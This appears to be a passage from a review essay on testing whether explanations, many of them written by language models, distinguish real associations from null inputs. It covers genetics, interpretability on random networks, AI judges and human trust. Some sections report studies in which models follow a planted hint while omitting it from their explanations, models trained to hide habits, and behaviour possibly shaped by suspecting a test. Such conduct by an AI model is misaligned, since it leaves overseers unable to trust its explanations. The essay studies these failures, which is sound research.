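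A sensible explanation can also count against a real effect. For example, an experiment found that turning down ATR, a DNA-repair gene, changed the activity of CD47, a gene involved in how cells stick together. Gemma 2 put the probability of an effect at 0.25 when given only the gene names, and at zero when given standard descriptions of both genes. When asked to reason at length, it wrote that the genes' functions had no readily apparent direct relationship.

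The 0.625 is a pooled score, so it raises the same doubt as the pooled drug scores. A model could get part of that score by predicting which genes affect many others, even if it can't predict which genes each one affects.

### Much-studied genes and stronger models

Other tests measure the preference for well-known names more directly. *Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models* (2025) examines how models from the GPT-4 period ranked candidate genes for patients with rare diseases. The models tended to rank a gene higher if ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants and their effects on health, had more submissions about it. This preference can be correct, since genes that cause disease attract more research, but it puts any new gene at a disadvantage. It resembles the way Claude 3.5 Sonnet named C4A at every locus. The models also ranked genes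 lower when those genes appeared later in the prompt.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a stronger but less convincing result. In its hardest multiple-choice test, every family of models showed a strong negative correlation, from −0.76 to −0.95, between being correct and choosing a popular answer. However, all three wrong answers to each question were by design more popular than the right one, so even random guessing would produce a negative correlation.

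Stronger models might rely less on fame if they know more about obscure genes. *SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on facts about human genes. It compared genes whose symbols begin with "LOC", which usually have very few papers about them, with all other genes. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Chromosome location: LOC genes | Chromosome location: other genes | Gene type: LOC genes | Gene type: other genes |
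|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 24% | 62% | 65% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26% | 65% | 60% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 69% | 54% | 94% |

The gap in accuracy between obscure and better-known genes was wider in the newer models. GPT-5 was far more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo about the better-known genes, but less accurate about the type of the obscure ones. These questions tested facts rather than mechanisms, but a model that cannot identify a gene's type has little basis for explaining what the gene does.

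Newer models were also not always better at recognising that a question had no right answer. When "no right answer" was the correct choice for a gene's chromosome location, GPT-4o chose it 91% of the time and GPT-5 chose it 56% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 50% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 24%.

Stronger models therefore seem to improve unevenly. They answer yes less indiscriminately, and they probably make more use of evidence in the prompt. There is much less sign that, without such evidence, they can identify which drug affects a given gene. But GPT-5.4 mini is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and no one seems to have published within-gene scores for the strongest current models. GPT-6 Astra's success in forecasting economics experiments suggests that such a model might do better, although Astra was given detailed study plans.

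## The same test on explanations of how AI models work

Researchers also use language models to explain what happens inside other neural networks. A language model reads some of the texts that activate one component of a network and describes what they have in common, such as mentions of economic development. The description is another mechanism story for a statistical association, this time between the component's activity and certain words.

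Null inputs are unusually easy to build for AI models. Researchers can give a network random weights, which ensures that it has learned nothing, whereas geneticists can rarely be certain that a locus has no effect on a trait. Researchers can also keep a trained network and shuffle the labels on the data they use to study it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of spots it tested. The paper lists several popular methods for explaining neural networks that produce plausible explanations even when the network is random. A statistical correction removes only the easy cases, because in the harder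 ones the effect is well above chance but also appears in a random network.

### Describing the parts of a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested descriptions of this kind on language models with random weights. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. The individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a sum:

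activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction, and each z measures how strongly that direction is present. Almost all the z values are zero for any one token. Researchers call each component of the sum a latent and hope it stands for something the model has learned.

Heap and colleagues used models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, describe each one from the texts that activated it most. They then gave Llama the description and some passages with certain tokens marked, and it had to identify the passages where the right tokens were marked for that latent. The score was an AUROC, so a useless description would get about 0.5. Each score measures how well a description fits one latent, not how well the scores separate trained networks from random ones.

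They compared the trained models with three versions with random weights. One had the weights from before training began. The other two had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, but one of these kept the trained model's initial representation of each token. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word had a different representation each time it appeared.

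For the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was larger in small models.

Some of the descriptions of latents in random networks were confabulations. One latent responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and a lighting company's name, but Llama described it as responding to nouns for people or things that have authority over something. However, a latent that responds to a single token is usually easy to describe correctly, and random networks have many of these. They may have so many because text is already sparse, since any particular word or concept is absent from most passages. If the input is x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same z, and therefore the same pattern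 of what is present. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can create sparse patterns of their own, and left open which effect matters more.

They then measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the latent's activity that falls on each token, so a latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random models, it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex from layer to layer. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still received good descriptions, a difference that was not visible in the average score.

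Heap and colleagues therefore concluded that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned, but they did not conclude that autoencoders find nothing. Critics in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, mostly accepted the result but blamed the scoring. One pointed out that latents that respond to a single token are the easiest to describe, and that all the sampled latents from random networks in the paper's appendix were of this kind. Anthropic researchers had tested a tiny model with random weights in 2023 and could not make sense of the latents that responded to more than one token. Another commenter found it unsurprising that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model.

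Both sides think the average score is a poor measure, so they disagree less than the paper's title suggests. The descriptions often reported a real association between a latent and a word, but it would be a mistake to treat that association as evidence of something the network had learned. Similarly, genes on a false list can share a function that has nothing to do with why they are on the list.

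### Different nulls, different verdicts

The descriptions in Heap and colleagues' study look very informative when compared with the noise control, but their scores are almost no help in distinguishing a trained network from one with random weights.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the directions at random values. In another, they did the same to the weights that determine which texts activate each latent. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

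GPT-4o mini described 200 latents from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate them. Its average accuracy was 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But when the activation patterns were random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Two other measures, reconstruction and causal editing, also depended on what was random. Reconstruction is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Causal editing tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact in the model's output without altering another, for example by changing the country of Paris to Japan while keeping French as the language spoken there. The two columns come from different types of autoencoder.

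| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Random directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random activation patterns | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how close the soft-frozen version comes to full training. But that version is a weak null because it can still learn a lot. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows it to turn by up to 37 degrees, and the rest of the autoencoder could learn freely. It might therefore deserve a good score. The fully random versions are stricter nulls, and full training clearly beats them on both measures in the table.

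Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could check the answers directly. In the more realistic of two tests, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation. The fourth, the design that Heap and colleagues mainly used, recovered 43%. So even without the soft-frozen comparison, there are good reasons to distrust the usual scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited a standard set of these scores and recommended abandoning two of them.

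### An effect that shuffled labels reproduced

A random control can also be too easy to beat. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether a model that explains its own answer uses whatever caused the answer or makes up a reason afterwards. Models answered multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which an unnamed expert endorsed a wrong option. With this sentence, the three main models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B) chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. They mentioned the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of their explanations, much as the shoppers in the stocking experiment did not mention the stockings' position.

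A model might still use the expert's opinion internally without mentioning it. To look for this, Eftekharizadeh compared each model's activations when the expert named one wrong option with its activations when the expert named another. These differences gave a direction for each pair of options, which captured 94% to 97% of the variation between the two conditions in new questions. The next step was to erase that direction v from the activations h,

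h − (h · v)v

and measure how the model's explanation changed. On the scale used, 1 is the change produced by having the expert name the other option. The answer itself stayed fixed.

The largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was 0.0028, or 0.28% of the full change. It was small but statistically clear. Eftekharizadeh compared it with two nulls. The first was a random direction with the same overall spread as the model's activations. The real direction had a larger effect in all three repetitions, even though erasing the random one removed about 1.9 times as much from the activations.

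For the second null, Eftekharizadeh shuffled the labels for which option the expert had named, then fitted a direction in the same way. This direction should carry no information about the expert's choice, but it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The edits were of similar size, so edit size does not explain the result. The random direction shows the effect of editing a typical part of the activations. The shuffled direction also keeps whatever the fitting procedure picks up from these particular prompts, and that seems to account for most of the effect. The remainder is roughly 0.08% of the full change.

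Shuffling also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared, so Eftekharizadeh calls the comparison a stress test and does not claim that it isolates the expert's choice. Erasing the direction had no detectable effect, or a negligible one, on the other two main models. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test once, when the direction's value was swapped for the one from the other condition. But the real edit was about three times as large as the shuffled one and twelve times as large as the random one, which could explain the pass.

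In another experiment, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the moment of answering into the moment of explaining, which changed the output by 0.194. Copying activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option changed it by almost as much, 0.189. Almost any copied activations would apparently have had a similar effect, just as some genes respond to almost any drug.

Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these methods did not establish a connection, which does not mean that the models' explanations ignore the expert. If the random direction had been the only control, the result in Llama-3.2-3B would have looked like a discovery.

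### Suggesting causes or choosing between them

Random weights and shuffled labels are artificial tests. In practice, a researcher with a puzzling model usually has several sensible explanations and needs to know which is right. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read a model's activations help researchers identify the right explanation.

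The researchers began with odd behaviour in real conversations. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, misread a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had evidently caused it. The researchers turned experiments like this into claims that a certain edit would change a certain behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims also looked sensible, because they were ideas the agent had chosen to test.

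A predictor model read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also use one of three tools. Activation oracles answer questions about a model's activations, natural-language autoencoders describe activations in prose, and sparse autoencoders list the active latents with their descriptions. The table gives AUROCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
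|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same for a second target model, and it didn't change after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

The first column supports the optimistic view. Without any tools, Opus 4.8 accepted 73% of the true claims and 26% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, even though the false claims were plausible. These are 2026 models, but they had a full conversation to read, and the researchers had removed claims whose causes seemed too vague to predict.

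The tools' explanations usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. Its output included at least one supporting hint for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Most of that information was already in the conversation.

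Some hints were misleading. In one case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", a name the user had never mentioned and that Gemma had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly attributed the choice to xqc's fame. Its estimated probability that changing the default would matter fell from 0.56 to 0.32, although changing it did matter.

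Defenders of such tools can reply that this is the wrong test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural-language autoencoders in 2026. Karvonen and colleagues report them as arguing that the tools are best at suggesting hypotheses, because their output is not reliable enough to trust fully. A separate experiment can then test each hypothesis, as with POPPER. The tools have also helped in contests where researchers trained a model to hide a strange habit and others had to discover it. In these contests, the habit often appears in the model's activations as a concept that is absent from the conversation.

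Karvonen and colleagues answer that suggestions are already easy to get. They took the four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five guesses. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data, in which only the prompts had been translated. The autoencoder's cause was among the first three guesses in 74 of 80 attempts, and was the first guess in 57. They expect that a leading model can nearly always get close to the right cause within 10 to 100 guesses, which leaves the harder job of picking out the right guess.

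There were only four cases, and the researchers wrote the descriptions knowing the answers, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Karvonen and colleagues also accept that suggestions are valuable when someone is searching thousands of conversations for anything odd, or looking for a hidden habit. Three of the four also worked on the natural-language autoencoder, so the criticism does not come from a rival group. Their test is also limited, because anyone who can edit the prompt can run the experiment and doesn't need a prediction. The tools matter most where no such experiment is possible, for example when researchers want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested.

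Still, their argument is stronger when the goal is to explain a particular behaviour. If a behaviour has ten plausible causes and only one is right, a tool that can rule out a few is more useful than one that adds an eleventh.

Training helped more than the tools did. After training on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 on new claims. A different model trained on the same claims predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well, so Qwen seemed to have no advantage in predicting its own behaviour. Training models to write explanations worked less well. Their explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

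## Can scientists and AI judges recognise a story about nothing?

A mechanism story has to convince someone, so a generator's hit rate and false-alarm rate depend partly on who reads its output. In the firefighter and classroom experiments, people readily accepted explanations of false findings, but most of those readers were students and volunteers. A geneticist who knows that a gene is inactive in the lungs might reject a story linking that gene to asthma, even if it would convince almost anyone else.

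If a convincing mechanism can be written for any association, experts should accept stories about null inputs nearly as often as stories about real associations. If knowledge can separate the two, experts should notice that the stories about null inputs are weaker, and so should a second model acting as a judge. The question matters even to researchers who use a separate test to judge the stories, because someone still has to choose which of a thousand stories to test.

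### What scientists thought of AI hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-generated hypotheses. OpenAI's o3-mini reduced each paper to its background and central question, leaving out its answer. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses, and each scientist rated five of them. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

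The scientists scored each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability, and also rated how willing they were to pursue it. They used the whole scale and scored weak ideas harshly. Probability influenced their willingness most. An extra point of probability went with 0.31 points more willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

However, the survey instructions defined probability as "how believable the hypotheses sound" and added that a probable hypothesis should be intuitive. Nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true, so the survey shows only which ones convinced experts. The scientists also knew that AI had written the hypotheses.

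Scientists gave higher probability ratings to hypotheses that resembled their own work. They may have been right to, since they know that work best, but a serotonin researcher in the 1990s would presumably have given a false story about the serotonin transporter gene a high rating too. Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they rated them no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. Their reluctance does not by itself show that they are better at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

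### Models seldom propose that there is no effect

Bao and colleagues also counted how often people and models proposed a null hypothesis of their own accord. They counted only cases where the researcher expected to find no effect, not the formal "no difference" hypothesis that accompanies every statistical test. In one example, the human researchers predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not alter their hostility to the other party. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would reduce hostility, and o3 predicted that the effect would depend on how partisan a person already was.

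Authors proposed a null hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, and nearly all the models did so in fewer than 0.4%. When the authors had proposed one, none of the models did in 90.6% of cases. The models were still somewhat sensitive to the question, since at least one proposed a null in the other 9.4%. That is about five times the rate across all papers, which the published percentages imply is roughly 2%.

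Bao and colleagues suspect that the models learned this habit from the scientific literature, since researchers rarely publish results that show no effect. Training models to please users might also contribute, but the evidence is mixed. Two small models proposed far fewer nulls after being tuned to follow instructions, while a third proposed slightly more.

The prompt may explain part of the gap. It asked for "publishable" and "novel" hypotheses and told the models to be creative, which gave them little encouragement to predict no effect. Bao and colleagues doubt that asking models to say "no" more often would be enough, but they base this on an experiment with AI judges. Ishikawa and colleagues found that giving models permission in one sentence made most of them much more willing to call random numbers random, and nobody has shown that the same sentence would fail here.

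### AI models as judges

Generators produce far more stories than experts can read, so researchers often have other models rate them. *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a system that builds mechanisms linking drugs to diseases. One of its tests had no accepted mechanisms for comparison, so three models scored each generated mechanism from 1 to 5 on qualities such as biological plausibility and coherence. Each judge rated the mechanism in three different orders, and the final score was the average of all nine ratings. Averaging reduces random variation but does not remove a bias that all three judges share.

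*From Residuals to Reasons* also uses three judges, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate formulas and their explanations. The evaluation covered eight real datasets but left out an artificial one, the only dataset where the researchers had planted the answer and could have compared the ratings directly with it.

Bao and colleagues compared three AI judges from 2025 with the scientists, using the same instructions and scale. On every quality, the correlation between the judges' ratings and the scientists' was at most 0.35, which means that one set of ratings accounts for at most about 12% of the variation in the other. The judges rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, and explicitly asking them to use extreme scores barely changed this.

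The judges did better when they compared two hypotheses directly. The table shows how often each judge favoured the hypothesis the scientist had rated more probable.

| Judge | Scored each hypothesis separately | Compared the two directly |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 60% |

The figures for separate scores are low partly because the judges rated both hypotheses nearly the same. Direct comparison avoids that problem, but the judges' preferences changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

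Experts also often disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can match them. In a separate set of conference reviews, Bao and colleagues found that reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. Still, a model that Bao's team trained on the scientists' ratings reached 67% for the probability of biology hypotheses, so the ratings contain a pattern that the ordinary judges missed. A model trained this way learns what scientists in a field find believable, including any mistakes they share.

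AI judges also seem to favour AI writing when they rate novelty. DeepSeek R1 gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' own hypotheses 6.20. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages were 6.67 and 4.36. Both judges rated the two groups about equally for probability.

Other comparisons are smaller. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), experts rated AI explanations of neural networks 0.4 to 0.6 points lower than beginners did, while Claude Opus rated them 0.5 to 0.6 points higher than the human raters did. In *HypER* (2025), by contrast, human experts rated 15 hypotheses higher than an AI judge did. The two rankings of feasibility were almost unrelated, though 15 cases are too few to conclude much.

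People and AI judges both seem to favour longer explanations. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), the length of an explanation for a product recommendation correlated with its rating at 0.46 for people and 0.51 for AI judges. A generator could therefore raise its ratings by writing more, even when the association it explains is spurious.

Judges do much better when they have something to check the text against. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on sound and faulty cases, so guessing scores 50%. Judges that could not see the source document scored at most 58.7%, while those that could see it scored at least 77.5%. If a judge made both kinds of error equally often, these scores would correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.4 and 3.4. Without the document, three successively higher tiers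 of model scored almost the same (57.5%, 56.5% and 58.7%).

This fits Kamitani and Shirakawa's argument that a judge with no independent information cannot add evidence. But a source document mainly helps a judge check whether a story matches it. If an association is false, the source may be the paper that reported it, and a story can match that paper perfectly.

### Can explanations help people spot wrong answers?

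*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) showed high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems with known answers from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw one of the following: the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument written afterwards to support the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

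| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help. This is stronger than their figures support. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so it gave them some useful information. Two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a difference of seven points.

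All five ratios are low. If 10% of answers were right, an accepted answer would have only about a 14% chance of being right, even at the best ratio. Participants were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. They called the one-sided argument helpful most often (83% of the time), although the group that saw it accepted the most wrong answers. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they did not.

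Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a similar mismatch. They showed 50 people reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats and planted a single error in some of it. People preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the error in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the preferred formats, they also more often reported errors in reasoning that had none.

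Several other studies found that people's confidence rose without a matching improvement in their judgement. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. In *Explaining Too Much?*, summaries of a model's reasoning raised trust but not performance. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several styles of advice. Every style raised confidence, including those that did not improve accuracy, and people's favourite style produced no reliable gain in accuracy.

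Some evidence suggests, however, that readers notice the quality of reasoning. In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), a study of 68 people checking facts, correct reasoning increased trust, but so did wording that sounded certain. *What large language models know and what people think they know* reports a more promising result. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of an explanation reflected the model's internal confidence.

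### Explanations written for a different case

A placebo can show whether readers respond to the content of an explanation or just to having one. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tried this with forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 explained each forecast in prose, using a method whose explanations had scored above 4 out of 5 for quality in earlier work. The same two models then stood in for human readers and estimated the size of the forecast's error. They were given no explanation, the right one, or a placebo written for a different week.

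| Explanation | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Written for this week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Written for another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence, but the evidence is weak. The increases were small, and the increase from the wrong week's explanation was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). In another of their experiments, adding an explanation to the full set of numbers did not significantly raise confidence.

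Their last experiment gave a clearer result and was closer to a test on null inputs. The researchers corrupted the data behind the forecasts, for example by making recent winter consumption look unusually low, and asked the readers whether each forecast was reliable. The readers caught 30% of the unreliable forecasts without explanations and 15% with explanations, which described the corrupted numbers as if they made sense.

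If calling a forecast reliable counts as accepting it, the readers' likelihood ratio fell from about 1.4 to 1.2, because they accepted slightly more of the sound forecasts and many more of the bad ones. The study covers only one household and two older models. Lukassen and colleagues did not test people, but suspect they would be misled more.

### No blind test of real and null stories

No one seems to have published a blind test in which experts rated mechanism stories for real and null associations side by side. The closest study is a pilot in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, which describes TxGNN, a system that predicts new uses for existing drugs. TxGNN explains each prediction with a chain of medical links between the drug and the disease, though it is not a language model. Twelve clinicians, researchers and pharmacists judged 16 predictions, 12 right and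 4 wrong. Their accuracy was 46% higher and their confidence 49% higher when they saw the explanations.

This improvement does not establish that experts can use mechanisms to tell right predictions from wrong ones, because accepting more predictions would also raise accuracy. Three quarters of the predictions were right, so anyone who accepted all of them would have scored 75%. Suppose a participant who cannot tell right from wrong accepts half of the predictions at random without explanations, and 96% at random with them. Accuracy would rise from 50% to 73%, also a 46% improvement. Separate results for the four wrong predictions would settle the question, but the published summary combines them with the rest. The review *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* treats the pilot as evidence that the explanations are useful for interpretation, not as experimental confirmation of them.

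Some studies have had experts rate mechanisms blind. In *Language-dependent variation in observed mechanistic performance of web-enabled large language models*, two experts independently scored 480 AI explanations about the immune system. The questions ranged from basic defences to choosing treatments, so the scores measure how well the models explained immunology. Okonkwo and colleagues' experts also rated blind, but they saw nothing from the shuffled paths.

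BrainBench put real and false findings side by side, and neuroscientists chose the real abstract 63.4% of the time. If they judged abstracts one at a time with the same ability, and topic made no difference, they would accept about 60% of real findings and 40% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. This rough estimate applies to altered results, not to mechanism stories. A story could help an expert by mentioning something they can check, or it could make a false finding easier to believe.

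A high rating from experts has no known value as evidence that an association is real unless the experts have also rated stories about false associations. If they rated only stories about real ones, the rating gives at best a hit rate. The same goes for AI judges that researchers have checked against experts, because agreeing with experts helps only if the experts can tell real associations from false ones. The candidate gene papers show that experts sometimes accept plausible mechanisms for false associations, since editors and reviewers let many of these mechanisms through. The papers cannot show how often this happens, because nobody counted the false associations that editors and reviewers rejected.

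## How to measure whether explanations separate real associations from false ones

Researchers can measure how well a convincing explanation indicates a real association by giving a generator a mix of real associations and null inputs and scoring its explanations for both in the same way. Many published evaluations use easier measures, such as how many known facts a model recovers or how consistently it repeats an answer, but these don't provide a false-alarm rate.

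### Recall and repeated answers

In *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*, Tewari, Dahl and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could rebuild three networks of interacting genes and proteins. Specialists had assembled the networks by hand from published experiments. Given the list of genes in each network, the models recovered 24% to 65% of the known connections.

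A reviewer objected that this measured only recall. The first version of the paper did not report how many wrong connections the models had listed. Every gene also belonged to the network, so the models never had to exclude one. The prompt asked for more than zero interactions, so it did not allow the models to answer that there were none.

One of the networks, which controls the growth of heart muscle cells, has 106 components and 191 known connections out of 11,236 possible ones. A program that listed every possible connection would have a recall of 100%, though only 1.7% of its answers would be right. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure. As Tewari and colleagues pointed out in their reply, a program that listed nothing would look very accurate (98.3%), because nearly all the possible connections are absent. A program that found 65% of the real connections with a false-alarm rate of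 5% would also list about 550 wrong ones, so only about 18% of its answers would be right.

Tewari and colleagues also measured precision, the share of listed connections that are right, and found it generally much higher for Gemini than for the other two models. They were reluctant to call connections false for being absent from the hand-built networks, since those networks are incomplete. They did not add irrelevant genes to the inputs because nobody has a definitive list of genes that play no part in a network, which is a problem for any test on null inputs.

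Consistent answers can also be wrong. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 to select genes that met certain criteria from a table of statistical results, and ran each task ten times per model. The reference answers came from a standard statistical program. Riasat compared lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one, and ranges from 0 (no genes in common) to 1 (identical lists).

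| Jaccard index | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes below a strict threshold, compared with the reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Genes between the strict threshold and a looser one, compared with the reference | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Top 20 borderline genes, compared with the reference | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Top 20 borderline genes, compared between repeated runs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

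Repeating a prompt measures how random a model's output is, and a model can repeat a false mechanism as consistently as a true one. In one study, GPT-5.2 returned the same 20 borderline genes every time, and few were on the reference list. In another task, Claude listed 20 genes per run that were not in the table. Its scores of zero, even on the simplest task, suggest that it may not have read the table properly. The study used one dataset and did not ask for explanations, but a mechanism generator would have the same problem.

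### Null inputs from easy to hard

Some null inputs are much easier to reject than others. This table ranks six kinds, roughly from easiest to hardest, for a generator that explains genetic associations.

| Null input | How to build it | What a low false-alarm rate rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random genes | Draw genes from the whole genome | The system explains any list |
| Matched random genes | Draw genes that are as well studied as the real ones | It explains any list of familiar genes |
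| Swapped traits | Give one trait's genes to another trait | It relies on the gene's general reputation |
| Reversed direction | Keep the gene and trait, but exchange "raises" and "lowers" | It knows of a link and explains either direction |
| Chance hits | Shuffle the trait among participants and repeat the whole analysis | It mistakes patterns created by the analysis for biology |
| Refuted associations | Collect published findings that much larger studies contradicted | It accepts the kind of false finding that has convinced scientists |

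An easy null makes a system look better than it is when it differs from the real associations in a way unrelated to their truth. Genes drawn at random are mostly obscure, while the genes in published findings tend to be well known. A program that only counted the papers about each gene could therefore separate the two fairly well. A tester can remove this clue by matching the random genes to the real ones on number of papers, number of recorded functions and usual activity. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest something similar for their audit of Kosmos. Their random gene sets treated all genes as interchangeable, although genes in the same pathway are not independent.

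Comparison with random genes is sometimes a stricter test than the one researchers had been using. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* re-examined 47 published gene sets, most of which researchers had linked to breast cancer outcome, and confirmed an association for 42. Only 18 had a stronger association than 95% of random gene sets of the same size, and 11 did worse than the median random set. Predicting survival better than chance had been too easy a test, because most random sets also passed it.

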